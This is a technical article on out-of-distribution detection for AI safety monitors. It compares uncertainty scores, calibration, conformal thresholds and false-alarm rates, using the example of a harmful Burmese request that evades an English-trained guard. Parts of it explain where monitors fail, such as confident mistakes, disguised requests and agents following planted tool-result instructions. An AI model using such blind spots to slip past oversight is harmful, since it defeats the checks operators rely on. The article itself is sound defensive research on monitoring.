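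Liu, Wang and colleagues used their injected dropout on a similar problem. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-4B and looked for places where several next tokens were likely. At each place, they forced the model to continue with each alternative and checked whether it still reached the right answer. It usually did in 271 cases, so those alternatives were harmless, but it usually failed in eight others. The mutual information from the dropout passes separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.51, which is no better than chance. Position in the text separated them much better, with an AUROC of 0.83, because the harmful alternatives tended to come early in the solution.

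This result is uncertain because there were only eight harmful cases and few passes. A variance estimated from five passes has a standard error of about 70% of its true value, and the mutual information is probably similarly noisy. Liu, Wang and colleagues also made the task harder by looking only at places where the model was already undecided. Still, their experiment is one of the few that test dropout noise in a modern language model against something other than calibration, and they found no visible signal in the noise.

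A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" avoids most of the problem with wording. The problem returns if the model writes out its reasoning first, because a small change in an early sentence can alter everything after it. In that case, an engineer can generate several complete answers and compare their meanings. This doesn't need dropout, since language models normally choose each token at random from the likely ones. Of the 21 methods Ou and colleagues benchmarked, two that measure agreement among such answers had the best overall results.

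A model's sampled answers can agree with one another and all be wrong, as can the members of an ensemble. Liang and colleagues describe a mathematics question on which this happened with a small model. If a guard model writes five different explanations of why a harmful Burmese request is safe, a measure of agreement in meaning will show almost no uncertainty.

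## Tests of uncertainty scores as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement among dropout passes is one of many scores an operator could use to flag unfamiliar inputs, and most of the others need only one pass through the network. To compare the scores, researchers give a trained classifier a mix of familiar and OOD inputs and compute the AUROC of each score.

### Five rivals to MC dropout

Let $f_k(x)$ be the classifier's score for class $k$ before the softmax, $p_k(x)$ the probability of class $k$ after the softmax, and $h(x)$ the feature vector that enters the last layer. Each formula below gives a number $u(x)$ that should be higher on unfamiliar inputs.

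The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to separate digits from noise. As a measure of unfamiliarity it becomes

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

The energy score uses the overall size of the class scores, which the softmax discards:

$$u(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Suppose a monitor gives its two classes scores of 6 and 1 on an English request, and 1.5 and −3.5 on a Burmese one. The top probability is 99.3% for both, but the energy is −6.0 for the English request and −1.5 for the Burmese one, so only energy ranks the Burmese request as less familiar. A monitor with a single output $s$ can't use energy this way. Its sigmoid is equivalent to a softmax over the scores $s$ and 0, so its energy is $-\log(1+e^s)$, which is highest for the requests it most confidently classifies as harmless.

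The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average $\mu_k$, relative to the covariance $\Sigma$ of the training features around those averages:

$$u(x) = \min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_k).$$

If the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 5 counts as 0.25 in the first direction and 25 in the second.

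The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the $j$-th closest feature vector $h_{(j)}$ in the training set:

$$u(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(j)} \rVert.$$

It makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If a class's training features form a ring, the centre of the ring has a Mahalanobis distance of zero but is far from every training example.

Ensemble disagreement is the average KL divergence of each network's prediction $p_m$ from the averaged prediction $\bar p$:

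$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_m \,\|\, \bar p\bigr).$$

This disagreement equals the remainder $I$ in the entropy formula. MC dropout uses the same measure but compares several passes through one network instead of several networks. For the five monitors in the earlier example, the disagreement is 0.002 bits on the English request and 0.36 bits on the Burmese one.

The two distances depend directly on the training data. If the company adds ten thousand Burmese requests to the stored examples, the nearest-neighbour distance of the next Burmese request can fall even if no weight in the network changes. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that computing such statistics over the full training corpus of a large language model is impractical. But a monitor's own training set is much smaller. Storing one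 vector of 4,096 activations for each of the 86,800 prompts in WildGuardMix takes about 0.7 gigabytes.

### The ranking as data shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested how several methods behave as inputs move gradually away from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs and then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. The methods included an ordinary network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, dropout before the last layer only, and an ensemble of ten networks.

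With mild distortion, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. As the distortion increased, every method got worse, but ensembles stayed the most accurate and the best calibrated. Dropout did worse than ensembles but consistently better than temperature scaling. Doubling the number of filters in ordinary and dropout networks didn't improve them under medium or strong distortion, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of the gain.

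Dropout applied only before the last layer, so that all passes share the same features, did worse than the ordinary network on both distorted photographs and house numbers.

The ranking varied by task. A method that learns a Gaussian for each weight did best on handwritten digits, but the team had trouble training it on larger problems. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing its input categories with random ones. When they replaced more than 60%, dropout's probabilities had a lower squared error than the ensemble's.

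Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. Only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about the posts on other topics. MC dropout with just five passes separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than the ordinary network. Last-layer dropout gave more confident wrong answers than the ordinary network, especially on the unrelated sentences.

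Most of these results concern calibration and accuracy rather than detection.

### Near and far inputs

Detection benchmarks usually divide inputs from new classes into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the familiar ones, and far-OOD inputs, which look different. For a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and a picture of a digit is far-OOD.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including MC dropout with 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.5 and ensembles of ten networks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested the four single-pass scores but not MC dropout. The first six rows of the table give AUROCs from *probly*, and the last four give those from *OpenOOD v1.5*. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and the ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes.

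| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| MC dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Gaussian fitted to each class's features | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
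| Maximum softmax probability (2023) | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy (2023) | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance (2023) | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour (2023) | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

On CIFAR-10, MC dropout did worse than the single network, even though it used a hundred forward passes. On ImageNet, the two differed by no more than the variation between training runs. Ensembles beat both in every column, but their lead over the single network on near-OOD ImageNet photographs was less than one percentage point.

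The comparison may be somewhat unfair to both methods. Hofman and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 on both datasets, which is high for an image network. Their ImageNet ensembles all started from the same pretrained weights, so the networks had less chance to diverge. Figures from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks used different classifiers and the 2023 far-OOD group for ImageNet contains an extra dataset.

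Another result from the 2026 benchmark helps explain where an ensemble's signal comes from. The benchmark tested an ensemble that needs less compute because its ten final layers share all the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.502 for near inputs and 0.498 for far inputs, which is chance level. This agrees with the failure of last-layer dropout in 2019.

The second is how the ten predictions are combined into one score. Besides the average KL divergence, Hofman and colleagues tried a method called the credal wrapper. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, considers every prediction within those limits, and subtracts the lowest entropy among them from the highest. With the same ten trained networks, this raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.918 for near inputs and from 0.928 to 0.952 for far ones. An engineer could calculate the same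 score from dropout passes, so the poor result for MC dropout may be partly due to the choice of formula.

Dropout did slightly better on older benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, got AUROCs of 0.873 on near inputs and 0.904 on far inputs with dropout, compared with 0.869 and 0.896 with the maximum softmax probability and 0.906 and 0.932 with an ensemble. They ran each method only once, so dropout's small advantage over the softmax score could be chance.

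*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection* (2023) tested ImageNet classifiers with 30 dropout passes per image and scored each image by the entropy of the averaged prediction. This score detected unfamiliar classes better than the maximum softmax probability did, mainly among the easier classes. But the entropy of a single ordinary pass did almost as well, so most of the gain came from using entropy and little from dropout.

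Dropout can also outperform other methods and still be a weak detector. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tests classifiers of brain signals from people imagining movements. Dropout had the highest median AUROC on two of the three datasets, at 0.60 and 0.74, and ensembles had the highest on the third, at 0.69.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) finds that replacing each network in an ensemble with an approximately Bayesian one improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in ensembles of 10 or 20 networks, but made predictions on familiar data worse. The best kind of Bayesian approximation varied with the dataset and the model.

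### Which class fits, and where the input came from

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem, because these scores measure label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of the known classes fits an input. Detection requires a measure of OOD uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution at all. A classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar input, and it can also be confident in its label for an unfamiliar one.

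Ambiguous familiar inputs are common in ImageNet, where many photographs show several objects but have only one label. The classifier is rightly uncertain about a photograph of a desk that also shows a keyboard and a mug. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores distinguished such photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A monitor would have the same problem with the request "Write a plan for world domination", which is also familiar but ambiguous.

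Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs are especially dangerous. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified pictures of dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger networks made similar mistakes. The uncertainty scores of ImageNet classifiers did no better than chance at detecting close-up photographs of striped patterns. Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar photographs, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

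Detectors that measure distances between features can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because training rewards only features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck also fit a dog, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

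Li and colleagues ran what they call an oracle experiment to find out how much of this failure comes from the features and how much from the distance formula. For four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both. A real detector never has such examples for the inputs it will meet. The oracle still misclassified some images in the harder datasets, and they call this remaining error irreducible.

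That word is too strong for a linear classifier. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can draw curved boundaries, and a detector could also read earlier layers, where cats and dogs may still be distinguishable. The experiment still shows that a detector of this kind has limited information to use, even with help that no operator would have.

In a second version of the experiment, Li and colleagues tested the formula for the Mahalanobis distance by keeping only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others. An engineer who tunes a monitor's distance score on Burmese requests may therefore make it worse at detecting unfamiliar requests in English.

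Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to the two known classes. In another experiment, training a network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of outliers improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on unfamiliar-looking pictures of the known classes. A monitor trained this way could detect more Burmese requests but classify them less accurately.

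### Does the objection reach an exact posterior?

Li and colleagues extend their argument to epistemic uncertainty. They write that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior collapses onto a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't measure unfamiliarity.

The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every weight, which is false in two examples. In the earlier two-feature example, the weight on Burmese script keeps its full prior variance however many English requests the monitor trains on. In Young's example with two regions, one bit of uncertainty always remains.

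How much uncertainty remains depends on the prior. Suppose that one feature responds to an English phrase and another to its Burmese translation. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the correlation between the two weights is $\rho$. The training ratings contain noise with variance 1. After $n$ English requests with the phrase, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is $1/(n+1)$ for the English phrase and

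$$1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

for the Burmese one.

| Correlation in the prior | Burmese variance after 100 English requests | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The English variance is 0.01 after 100 requests and 0.000001 after a million. The Burmese request therefore stands out more as English data accumulate if the correlation is 0 or 0.9, but if the correlation is 1, it always looks as familiar as the English request.

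The English data are the same in all three cases, so only the prior determines whether the monitor detects that the Burmese request is unfamiliar. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) makes this point about the prior over functions, meaning which input-output curves are plausible under the model before it has any data. The network's architecture and the prior on its weights together determine this prior. Exact inference follows the prior over functions, even where that prior treats two different kinds of input as alike.

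Assuming a correlation of 1 can be reasonable. If the English phrase and its translation are equally harmful, the monitor can rate the Burmese request correctly, and its confidence is justified. But the assumption that lets the monitor generalise from English to Burmese also removes the warning that the Burmese input is unfamiliar. If the assumption is wrong, the monitor makes a confident mistake that no amount of English data will correct.

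Epistemic uncertainty therefore does not always vanish under an exact posterior, but whether an input is harmful and whether it is unfamiliar are still separate questions. Even a perfect Bayesian monitor measures uncertainty about harm, which may be low for an input from a new distribution.

As an experimental example, Li and colleagues fitted a Laplace approximation to a linear layer that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a fixed network. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of an ordinary network. This shows a weakness of last-layer methods, since enough familiar data can determine every weight that matters in that layer. But their results use the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement between plausible weights could shrink on all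 inputs yet remain larger on unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked. The same question applies to large networks, since ensemble disagreement also shrinks with model size.

### Which shifts the evidence covers

These scores may still be useful even if they are imperfect detectors. A score with an AUROC of 0.9 correctly ranks 90% of pairs made up of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, even if it always misses striped patterns. The scores also work better with larger models that have had broader training. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the maximum softmax probability missed 74% of unfamiliar plant and animal photographs with a small network that Li and colleagues tested, but 45% with a very large one trained on images from across the internet.

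This answer is most convincing for inputs that look very different from the training data. Energy and nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs of about 0.9 on far-OOD images for both datasets in the 2023 benchmark. But for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near and far partly by how easily existing detectors found them, so the high AUROCs on the far group partly reflect how that group was chosen. For CIFAR-10, they sorted the unfamiliar datasets by content, and most scores detected the far group only slightly better than the near group.

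The methods in the table are worse at detecting new classes that resemble known ones. On near-OOD ImageNet photographs, their AUROCs were between 0.55 and 0.79. The ranking of the methods also changes between datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the four single-pass scores on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 but third for ImageNet, so a company can't safely choose a score from a published ranking alone.

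These benchmarks also define "unfamiliar" differently from an operator. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photo of a dog as familiar because it still shows a dog, and in some of their tests a detector loses points for flagging it. All the methods had trouble with those tests. By the same rule, a request in Burmese is familiar because it is still either harmful or harmless. The AUROCs in the table measure how well a detector finds new classes, while the operator is looking for known classes in a new form. The 2019 tests on distorted photographs are closer to that case, and ensembles did best on them.

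The evidence on text is thin. For the language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the uncertainty scores missed nearly all the pairs from an unfamiliar dataset of image captions. But those pairs have the same three possible labels as the model's training data, so the model may have been confident because its answers were right. For the other dataset, drawn from questions about Wikipedia articles, Li and colleagues report a miss rate above 92% in their main text but between 83% and 88% in their appendix. The lower figures would mean that the scores caught two to three times as many pairs as random flagging.

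For a monitor that reads a language model's activations, a shift from English to Burmese may be one of the easier shifts to detect. A model that has learned to predict text in both languages must represent the difference between them somewhere, so a distance score at a suitable layer could measure it. An English request for an unanticipated kind of harm may be harder to detect, because its words and grammar are familiar and the monitor's training may never have required it to learn the feature that distinguishes the request.

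## Turning a score into an alarm

Suppose the company has found a score that tends to rise on Burmese requests. Its monitor already produces a probability of harm, which measures something different. The company still has to decide how to use the two numbers together, where to set the threshold, and what to do with a request that exceeds it.

### Two scores side by side

Most current monitors have one of two designs. A guard model reads the text of a request or response and predicts a single verdict word. Its probability of harm is the weight it gives to "unsafe" relative to "safe". *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard as examples. An activation probe reads the internal activations of the language model handling the request. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language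 Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) notes that developers already use probes against misuse in models open to the public. Oldfield and colleagues cite two systems that combine the designs, in which a probe checks every request and passes the uncertain ones to a language model.

Those systems use only the harm score to choose which requests get a second look, so a harmful Burmese request that scores 0.03 doesn't get one. An unfamiliarity score would give the monitor another basis for escalating requests.

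| Probability of harm | Familiar request | Unfamiliar request |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer it | Send it to a stronger model or a person |
| Middling | Run the next check | Send it to a stronger model or a person |
| High | Block it | Block it, and keep it for labelling |

The stronger model helps only if it understands Burmese better than the monitor does.

The company needs both scores because unfamiliarity and harm are different things. The unfamiliarity score will flag a harmless request for a soup recipe in Burmese. Only the harm score can catch a familiar, plainly worded English request for help with a poisoning. People can also disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one, and good results on undisguised requests are no evidence that a detector would catch it.

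### How reliable is the harm score?

The company would have little need for a second score if the harm score were well calibrated on every kind of request. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu ranked five of them, and their calibration errors ranged from 12.7% for OLMo-2-7B to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

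OLMo had the lowest error but was not a good monitor, since it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama had the opposite fault and flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, a difference hidden by the average. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change any verdicts. The guard models had better calibration and fewer false alarms, but several of them missed more harmful items of kinds that their documentation doesn't cover. An unfamiliarity score would be most useful for those kinds of items.

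Lek and colleagues improved calibration by changing what the guard model learns. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of a request $x$ and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the request is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The harm score is the difference

$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}),$$

and $\sigma(s)$ is the probability of harm. The calibration error was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard.

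Taking the difference discards information that an unfamiliarity detector could use. Suppose an English request has log-likelihoods of −40 and −43 under the two assumptions, and a Burmese request of the same length has −900 and −903. Both get a harm score of 3 and a probability of 95%, although the model reconstructs the Burmese text much less well under either assumption. Lek and colleagues also train the model to give text a high likelihood under its correct label, so one model could perhaps supply both a harm score and an unfamiliarity score. They evaluated only the harm score, so the unfamiliarity score would need a separate test.

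A guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict may not give a usable probability. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares such a guard with one that outputs only a label. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, leaving almost no scores in between for a threshold to separate. When the false-alarm rate was held at 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

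*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. On datasets absent from training, even the best of these models had a calibration error of 20.6%, but their AUROCs for separating right verdicts from wrong ones were high. An alarm only needs to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be right, so the high AUROCs are encouraging. However, an operator could not take "90% likely to be right" literally on new data.

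A probe can also become outdated when the language model changes. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether Llama Guard would call a model's answer unsafe. On two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, ordinary probes had average AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.886. Such a probe can't be used directly on another model, because that model's activations have different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos therefore described each activation by its angles to the activations of 600 fixed prompts, which any model can process. Probes trained on these angles scored 0.949 and 0.875 on the original model, and 0.864 and 0.836 on a different one. A distance score has a similar weakness, because after every model update the engineer has to run the stored training prompts through the new model before comparing new inputs with them.

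### Ten thousand false alarms

How many flags would a good unfamiliarity score produce? The following figures are calculated from a simple model, not measured on a monitor. Suppose that the scores of familiar and OOD requests both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the OOD average is higher by $d$. The difference between a random OOD score and a random familiar one then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

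$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to $d = 1.81$. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for familiar requests. The share of OOD requests that score above this threshold is $\Phi(1.81 - 2.33)$, or about 30%.

The table applies this to a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are OOD.

| AUROC | OOD requests caught | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
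|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 304 | 9,990 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 500 | 9,990 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 832 | 9,990 | 8% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.99, more than nine flags in ten are false, because familiar requests outnumber OOD requests by about a thousand to one. If a tenth of the OOD requests are harmful, the first row contains about 30 harmful requests among 10,300 flags. At a minute each, reviewing those flags would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. A stronger model could review them more cheaply. If it needs 20 times as much computation per request as the monitor, checking 1% of the traffic adds about a fifth to the monitor's total computation.

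A larger share of flags is correct when unfamiliar requests are common. If the company launches its chatbot in Myanmar and 10% of requests are suddenly OOD, a score with an AUROC of 0.90 gives about 30,400 true flags and 9,000 false ones. The overall flag rate also rises from about 1% to 3.9%. An operator would notice that increase, so even a score that misses most individual OOD requests can show that the traffic has changed.

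Real scores don't follow neat normal curves. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured how activation monitors with high AUROCs perform at fixed thresholds. These monitors predict harm-related properties, not unfamiliarity, but they need thresholds for the same reason. One monitor, with an AUROC of 0.957, combined activations with text features to recognise high-stakes requests. It caught 64% of these requests with a threshold intended to keep false alarms below 5%, and 74% with one intended to keep them below 10%.

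Gao set those thresholds cautiously, with only 69 examples to work from, and the actual false-alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.3%. At these rates, the normal curves give detection rates of about 48% and 67%, so the monitor detected somewhat more than the simple model predicts.

Another of Gao's monitors did much worse. It predicted whether an AI agent that had just read a tool result containing planted instructions would follow them. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them at least once. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas each case consists of up to ten, and a false alarm on any of them counts against the limit.

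False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks every message in a chat. If each harmless message has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a conversation of ten messages has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and one of twenty has a 64% chance. Errors within one conversation probably occur together, which would lower these figures. If a flag interrupts the whole conversation, the company should therefore set its limit per conversation.

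### Setting the threshold with familiar requests

Conformal anomaly detection is a way to choose a threshold without assuming that the scores follow any particular curve. The company sets aside $n$ familiar requests that played no part in training and records their unfamiliarity scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$. For a new request $x$ with score $u(x)$, it computes

$$p(x) = \frac{\#\{i : u_i \ge u(x)\} + 1}{n+1}$$

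and flags the request if $p(x)$ is below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. With 999 calibration requests and a limit of 1%, a new request that only four of them match or exceed has $p = 0.005$ and gets a flag. If 40 of them match or exceed it, $p$ is 0.041 and the request passes.

If the new request comes from the same distribution as the calibration requests, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The request is flagged only if its score is in the top nine, which has a probability of 0.9%. The false-alarm rate therefore stays below $\varepsilon$, whatever the score measures.

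This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With 999 requests and a limit of 1%, about one set in twenty would give an actual false-alarm rate above 1.4%. Gao uses a stricter rule that keeps the rate below the limit with 95% confidence. For a limit of $\varepsilon$, the rule needs at least $\log(0.05)/\log(1-\varepsilon)$ independent calibration examples, which is 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. One of Gao's four settings had only 23 examples, so the rule could not set any threshold there.

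Both guarantees fail if later familiar requests have a different distribution from the calibration set. In the experiment with the AI agent, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao calculates that a rate like 18.7% would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had the same distribution.

An overall limit also doesn't control how false alarms are spread across users. If 3% of the company's users write in Singlish, the alarm could flag a third of their familiar requests and still have a false alarm rate of 1% across all familiar requests.

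The guarantee doesn't cover detection. If the company used a random number as its score, the false-alarm rate would still be correct, but the alarm would catch only 1% of Burmese requests. Dropout variance could do worse. In the two-feature example, it was zero on the Burmese request, so all the calibration requests would have higher scores, $p$ would be 1, and the alarm wouldn't go off.

### Removing units until the answer changes

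The best evidence for an alarm based on dropout comes from Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*. They remove a language model's most active units, a few at a time, until its answer changes, rather than removing units at random as MC dropout does. They hypothesise that a specialised model stores familiar knowledge redundantly, so it can lose more units before its answers to familiar questions change.

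They tested MentaLLaMA, a model for mental-health analysis, and EYE-LLaMA, a model for ophthalmology. The procedure for each question is as follows.

1. Record the model's normal answer and find the 30 most active units in one layer at the last word of that answer.
2. Switch off five of these units, generate a new answer, and ask another language model whether its meaning has changed.
3. If it hasn't, switch off five more, and continue up to 30.
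4. Take 1 minus the fraction of the layer's units removed as the unfamiliarity score, and convert it into a conformal $p$-value.
5. Repeat this for layers 7, 15 and 22, and merge the three $p$-values by doubling their average.

Doubling the average of the layers' p-values keeps the false-alarm guarantee valid however strongly the layers are correlated. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 have an average of 0.09, which doubles to a merged p-value of 0.18.

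The unfamiliar questions came from CovidQA, which is about COVID-19 research, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | EYE-LLaMA, CovidQA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, CovidQA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| $p$-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Merged $p$-value | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

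These are good results for questions that are still medical. However, the comparison includes only variants of the same procedure, so it doesn't show whether removing units works better than a nearest-neighbour distance, ordinary confidence or MC dropout.

The rise in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77 between the first two rows is also puzzling. A $p$-value from a single layer ranks questions in the same order as the raw score, apart from ties, so converting one into the other should hardly change the AUROC. Something else must differ between the rows, perhaps the treatment of questions on which the answer never changed. A layer has no $p$-value for such a question, and if none of the three layers has one, the method classifies the question as familiar. This happened for 3% of the questions to EYE-LLaMA.

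The method may partly be detecting the format of the questions. MedMCQA is entirely multiple-choice, and Gupta and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers change more easily than free-form ones. Multiple-choice questions made up 41% of the familiar questions whose answers changed within ten units, but only 10% of those that needed more than 30. Format can't explain the whole result, because CovidQA has no multiple-choice questions and the AUROCs there were still 0.83 and 0.95.

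The alarm may not work at low false-alarm limits, because removing units five at a time allows only a few different scores per layer, and many familiar questions share the highest one. In a sample of familiar questions, 59% of EYE-LLaMA's answers changed after the removal of at most ten units in layer 15. If a third of those changed after the first five, the smallest $p$-value this layer could give would be about 0.2. The merged value of three layers could then never fall below 0.13, so an alarm with a 5% limit would never go off. The measured false-alarm rates stayed below the limit for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded some of the higher limits for MentaLLaMA. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough.

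The procedure would be simpler for a guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", because no second model would have to compare meanings. It would still need several extra passes per request. We also can't infer from two medical models whether a verdict on a Burmese request would flip sooner than one on an English request.

### A model of safe requests

An engineer can also leave the monitor's own network alone and describe the familiar requests directly. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, do this with a method called T3, which learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three published embedding models turn each prompt into vectors. In each embedding, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. It then computes four features of a new prompt:

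- whether the prompt falls inside any of these balls;
- how many of the balls contain it;
- what share of the reference prompts lie within the new prompt's own ball, which reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts;
- whether that ball contains any reference prompt at all.

The three embeddings give twelve features. A standard density model learns which combinations of these features are typical of safe prompts, and T3 raises an alarm on prompts with other combinations.

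T3 performed very well on hate speech and toxic text. On HatEval, a collection of hateful tweets, its AUROC was 0.990. At a threshold that caught 95% of the tweets, it flagged 4.1% of the safe prompts, while PolyGuard, the best competing system, flagged 26%. Ganguly and colleagues sometimes overstate T3's lead. In their introduction, they compare its 3.5% on another hate-speech set with 61.7% for "the best baseline", but their own results include a commercial service, Perspective API, at 10.7%.

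More importantly, the safe texts in these tests are instructions to a chatbot and the harmful ones are tweets, so a detector that merely recognised tweets would do just as well. The multilingual results have the same problem. T3 kept an AUROC of about 0.98 in 14 languages on one benchmark, but it was separating harmful prompts in languages such as German or Japanese from safe prompts that Ganguly and colleagues describe as English. A detector that flagged everything in German would also have scored well. Such a detector would suit an operator who wants to find unfamiliar languages, but not one who wants to block only harmful requests.

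T3's results varied when the safe and harmful texts were more alike. On OR-Bench, T3 learned from 3,500 safe prompts that look risky, then separated other such prompts from toxic ones with an AUROC of up to 0.934. At thresholds that caught 95% of the toxic prompts, its two versions also flagged 22% and 25% of the safe ones, while a small version of Llama Guard flagged 15%. On XSTest and BeaverTails, T3's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.73, below that of several guard models. On pairs of chatbot responses that differed only slightly, neither T3 nor any other method did better than chance.

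Simpler distance scores show even more clearly that harmful text need not be unusual. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, which means the harmful prompts usually looked more familiar than the safe ones.

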